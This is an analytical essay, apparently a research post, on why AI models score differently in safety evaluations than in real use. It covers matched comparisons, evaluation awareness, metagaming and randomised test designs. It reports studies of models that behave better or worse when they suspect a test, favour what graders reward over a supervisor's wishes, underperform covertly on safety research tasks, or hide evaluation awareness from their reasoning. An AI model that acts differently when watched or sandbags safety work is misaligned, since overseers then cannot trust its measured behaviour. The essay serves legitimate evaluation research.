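Let Y_e and Y_d indicate whether the model would show the behavior being measured if it received a prompt in a test or in real use, respectively. Let X be the prompt's measured features, and let S be 1 for evaluation prompts and 0 for prompts from real traffic. For prompts with the same features x, the gap between the test rate and the real-use rate is [P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 1) − P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 0)] + [P(Y_e = 1 | X = x, S = 0) − P(Y_d = 1 | X = x, S = 0)]. The first bracket is the difference between evaluation prompts and real prompts when both are given in a test. The second is the difference between the model's behavior in a test and in real use on the same real prompts.

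The first bracket compares different cases in the same setting, so it contains any differences that remain after matching. The second is the setting effect, because it compares the same cases across settings. Averaging both brackets over the traffic splits the whole matched gap into the same two parts. Success rates split in the same way, with the signs reversed.

A matched comparison has test results for test cases and production results for production cases. It has no results for production cases run in the test, and both brackets need that number. Here are three possibilities for the model with success rates of 46% and 70%:

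| | Harder setting | Harder cases | Both, in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases, in the test | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Production cases, in production | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Production cases, if run in the test (not observed) | 46% | 70% | 85% |
| Gap due to cases | 0 points | −24 points | −39 points |
| Gap due to setting | −24 points | 0 points | +15 points |

In the last column, the model behaves better in a test, which is the usual worry, but the test cases are so much harder that it still scores lower than in real use. The observed data are the same in all three columns. Matching on more features might shrink the gap from 24 points to 15, which would suggest that differences between cases caused about 9 of those points. The remaining 15 could still come from other differences between cases or from the model acting differently in a test.

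Some differences between tests and real use probably remain after matching. Test writers want cases that separate good models from bad ones, so they tend to write cases where obeying the warning gets in the way of the agent's goal. Many warnings in ordinary coding work are probably easier to obey. In real use, a person may also step in or approve a risky command.

The grader may also contribute to the difference. Long real sessions can be harder to judge, for example because the log doesn't include what the user had permitted. If the model's true success rate were 46% in both settings and the grader missed 44% of the violations in production, the measured success rate in production would be 70%.

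A sensitivity analysis found that if the setting had no effect, leftover differences between the cases would have to change the odds of success by a factor of at least 1.5 to produce the smallest gap, 10.2 points, and at least 4.8 to produce the largest, 37.4 points. In the invented example, unrecorded intent changed the odds of failure on sensitive prompts by a factor of 3.96, so differences between the cases could easily explain the smallest gap. The largest would be harder to explain this way, though it's possible for a test built to be difficult.

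The gap went in the same direction for all six models. If the gaps were independent and equally likely to go either way, all six would match only one time in 32. But the models come from one company and took the same test, so a harder set of cases would have pushed all six gaps in the same direction. The agreement is good evidence that this test understates how often these models respect warnings in comparable Codex work, but much weaker evidence that being in a test causes the difference.

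The ranking of the models is in some ways the most useful result. OpenAI says that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. A gap between test and production that was the same for every model would not change their order, but the gaps differed by up to 27.2 points, so two models whose test scores are closer than that could swap places. For example, a model that scores 50% in the test with a 10.2-point gap would succeed 60.2% of the time in production, while one that scores 40% with a 37.4-point gap would succeed 77.4% of the time. Six models are also very few for checking a ranking, since a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

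For the same reason, a developer can't correct the next model's test score by adding the average gap to it.

### Guessing what the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often misstated the test's objective. Uniformly harder cases would not produce that pattern by themselves, so the variation between models is some evidence about the cause.

They also counted how often the models' written reasoning said that the case was a test. Infobae gives rates of 57.0% to 83.7% in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in production, depending on the model. Awareness alone would have to have a very large effect to explain the largest gap. If it works only by changing how often the model thinks it is in a test, then

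gap = (awareness rate in test − awareness rate in production) × effect of awareness on success.

Awareness rates differ by at most 79.1 points for any of the models, so awareness would have to lower success by at least 47 points to produce a gap of 37.4 points. (Unspoken awareness could change this figure.) But when the researchers simply told agents that they were in an evaluation, success did not change significantly.

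That result is not decisive. Most attempts already showed awareness, so the announcement could change the model's belief that it was being tested only in the remaining 16.3% to 43.0% of attempts. If awareness lowered success by 20 points, the overall rate would fall by only 3 to 9 points, which a small experiment could miss. A model might also not believe the announcement.

The model's guess about what the test measured was much more closely related to success. According to Infobae, the model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, file or tool result to hijack an agent. An agent that mistakes a real warning for a planted one may treat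 ignoring it as the safe choice.

These figures alone don't show that the guess changed the behaviour, because a clearly worded warning would make both a correct guess and a correct action more likely. So Hsu and Arnesen also told agents what the test was for. Naming the right objective raised success substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it, so information about the objective affects what agents do. But telling an agent that the test measures whether it respects warnings is close to telling it to respect them, and may have a larger effect than the agent's own guess.

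Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap either. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall rate would have been 15.2 points higher. That is more than the smallest gap, but only about two-fifths of the largest.

In an experiment with web-browsing agents, *WARP* (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. The paper covers six models and four published tests of prompt injection. On one test, DoomArena, adding a cue that the task was an evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length that did not mention evaluation had no such effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

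The two results may have the same explanation. An agent that suspects it is in an injection test distrusts instructions it finds during the task. This helps when the instructions are attacks, as in DoomArena, and hurts when they are real warnings. If so, models don't behave consistently better or worse in tests, and an evaluator can't correct for the setting effect by assuming a direction. Assuming that a model fails at least as often in a test as in real use narrowed the range for the invented example. That assumption would be reasonable for Respecting Warnings but wrong for DoomArena.

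Training can make a model behave worse when it expects to be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would overstate how often that model helps ordinary users do harm.

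Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about grading. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks rather than stating the belief in the prompt, because models don't always accept claims made there. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain feature while another authority, such as the developer, wants its opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature. If the first produces it 90% of the time and the second 20%, the difference is 70 percentage points towards what graders reward.

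A model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The opposing authority rules out this explanation. When the user or developer wants the opposite style, the model has to follow either their preference or the graders'.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage before safety training, and the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't complete the task without it. Beliefs about what graders rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had little effect on the early version. As a check, they also measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its graders, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33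 for the unmodified model. These experiments show how training could create a setting effect, because a model that keeps promises when it expects a grade, and for that reason, may stop when it doesn't expect one. They don't directly compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use.

### How well can anyone measure awareness?

Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. All the models answered "test" too often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

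Williams and colleagues checked whether their simulated conversations looked real by measuring how often they were classed as tests. For GPT-5.2, the replayed conversations in simulated deployment were classed as tests no more often than production traffic (5.1% and 5.4%). The rate for traditional, hand-written evaluations was 98.9% to 100%.

Equal detection rates remove only one likely cause of a setting effect. The forecast for calculator hacking was still wrong by a factor of about 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. OpenAI also warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task came from a real user. This matters most for agents, whose sessions consist largely of tool responses.

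Asking a model about a transcript shows only whether it can recognise a test. To find out whether it thinks about tests while working, researchers search its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI look for a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model is metagaming if it obeys an instruction because a monitor might otherwise catch it, even if it has no view on whether it is in a test. Reasoning about what the graders want also counts, even when the model is wrong about it.

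In OpenAI's study, metagaming increased while o3 was being trained to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses whose reasoning identified the prompt as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On ability tests, that share stayed at zero.

How much a model reasons about being evaluated also depends on the consequences described in the prompt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model in one version of a test that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version that scoring below the threshold would block it. Both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation, but its reasoning about evaluation increased over training only in the first, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. Two tests in the same software can therefore produce very different amounts of evaluation awareness.

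A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses between the end of ability training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write the metagaming down. Anthropic has a similar concern that its own models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

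Rates from different studies are hard to compare. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns after people reviewed the flagged cases. The lowest production rate for awareness in the Codex cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied was 4.6%, more than a hundred times higher, even though metagaming is supposed to be the broader category. Their cases all contained something like a warning, which may make a model suspicious. Differences in models and in the criteria for counting a case could also contribute.

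Knowing exactly how often a model recognises a test would not show how much that awareness changes its behaviour. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 says that in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. If awareness in 43% of cases changed the failure rate in those cases by 2 points, the overall rate would move by less than a point, while awareness in 10% of cases that changed it by 50 points would move the overall rate by 5 points.

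### Why not match on awareness?

Treating recorded awareness as another covariate would remove part of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure, because the test setting is one of the causes of awareness. Comparing test cases that showed awareness with production cases that also did would therefore repeat the mistake of matching on the new model's refusals.

Suppose a model thinks it is being tested in 70% of test cases and 10% of production cases. In both settings, it succeeds 40% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 70% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is then 49% in the test and 67% in production. If the cases are otherwise identical, the test setting has lowered success by 18 points. Matching cases on whether the model thinks it is being tested gives a gap of zero, because it excludes any effect the test has through that belief.

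The evaluator could instead reweight the test cases so that those where the model showed awareness counted for only 10% of the total, which would correctly predict 67%. This works only if awareness has the same effect in both settings and nothing else about the setting matters. The evaluator would also need to know the new model's awareness rate in production, which nobody knows before release.

Matching on awareness can also create a gap where the setting has no effect at all. Suppose half the cases in each setting are plain and half are odd. The model succeeds on 80% of the plain cases and 40% of the odd ones, whatever the setting and whatever it believes. Odd cases make it more suspicious, and so does the test:

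| | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cases in which the model suspects a test | 50% | 0% |
| Odd cases in which the model suspects a test | 100% | 20% |
| Success when it suspects a test | 53% | 40% |
| Success when it doesn't | 80% | 62% |
| Overall success | 60% | 60% |

The model looks better in the test in both comparisons, by 13 and 18 points. In production, only odd cases make the model suspicious, while in the test some plain ones do too. The mix of cases therefore differs between the test and production in both the suspicious and unsuspicious groups. Even a perfectly matched or randomised set of cases would become unbalanced once the evaluator sorted it by awareness.

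The same caution applies to the success rates of 61.3% and 22.8% for different guesses about the test's purpose. They help explain how the test may affect behaviour, but an evaluator can use them to adjust the gap only by assuming that the cases behind each guess were alike.

### Randomising the setting

To isolate the setting effect, an experimenter has to give the model two versions of the same case, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. The cases should be a random sample of traffic, because the effect may differ on hand-written cases. For the agent clearing disk space, the real-looking version would keep the original conversation, file names, dates and project history. The test-like version might have placeholder names, no history and the tool responses typical of the company's tests. The task, the warning and the correct action must be identical in both, or the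 comparison will again mix the setting effect with differences between cases.

If the experimenter can afford only one run per case, a coin toss should decide which version the model gets. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, including in features that nobody recorded. A medical trial has to work this way because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A model can start afresh from the same point as often as the experimenter likes, so each case can serve in both conditions. With n cases, the estimated setting effect on the failure rate is

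(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − rᵢ),

where tᵢ is the share of failures in case i's test-like runs and rᵢ is the share in its real-looking runs. How hard a case is cancels out of the difference unless it changes the effect of the setting itself.

The number of runs depends on how common failures are. If success is near 50%, as in Respecting Warnings, about 400 runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. For a failure that occurs on 0.235% of prompts, detecting a doubling takes about 10,000 runs in each condition. (Both figures treat the runs as independent, and using the same cases in both conditions can reduce them.)

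The wording of the cues needs as much care as the cases. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI experiment on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the hidden scoring criteria when the task was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. The experiment compared two framings, not tests with real use, but it shows that one added instruction can change the size of an effect. An experimenter should therefore try several test-like versions, along with neutral additions of the same length like the one in *WARP*.

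Some studies randomise only part of what they compare. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* describes a study that gave six models 100 prompts labelled as evaluation and 100 labelled as deployment, each with and without an added cue. The experimenter controls the cue, so comparing responses with and without it gives the cue's effect. But the evaluation and deployment prompts also differ in content, so any difference in refusals between them could come from the setting, the content, or both.

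It would also be useful to vary what the agent is told about the test's purpose. The test-like and real-looking versions of each case could each be run with no stated purpose, the right one or a wrong one, making six conditions. If stating the right purpose closed the gap between the two versions, that would support Hsu and Arnesen's proposed explanation. If the gap remained, something else about the test would have to be responsible.

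The main weakness is that the real-looking condition is still a test. A model that recognises both versions as tests might behave the same way in each but differently with real users, and the experiment would then miss a large effect of the setting. Measuring how often the model identifies the real-looking version as a test, as with simulated deployment, is a partial check, but a model can be aware of a test without saying so.

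After release, the developer can avoid this by recording what the model did in a random sample of real sessions, then rerunning the model from the same starting points in the test environment. This gives the success rate of production cases in the test, which the matched comparison lacks. Suppose that rate were 61% for the model that succeeded on 46% of test cases and on 70% of production cases in real use. The setting would then account for 9 points of the gap, and differences between the cases would account for 15.

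Those figures might not hold for the next model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). It also expects that environments that look realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer would therefore have to repeat the experiment for each model, and could run the live part only after release.
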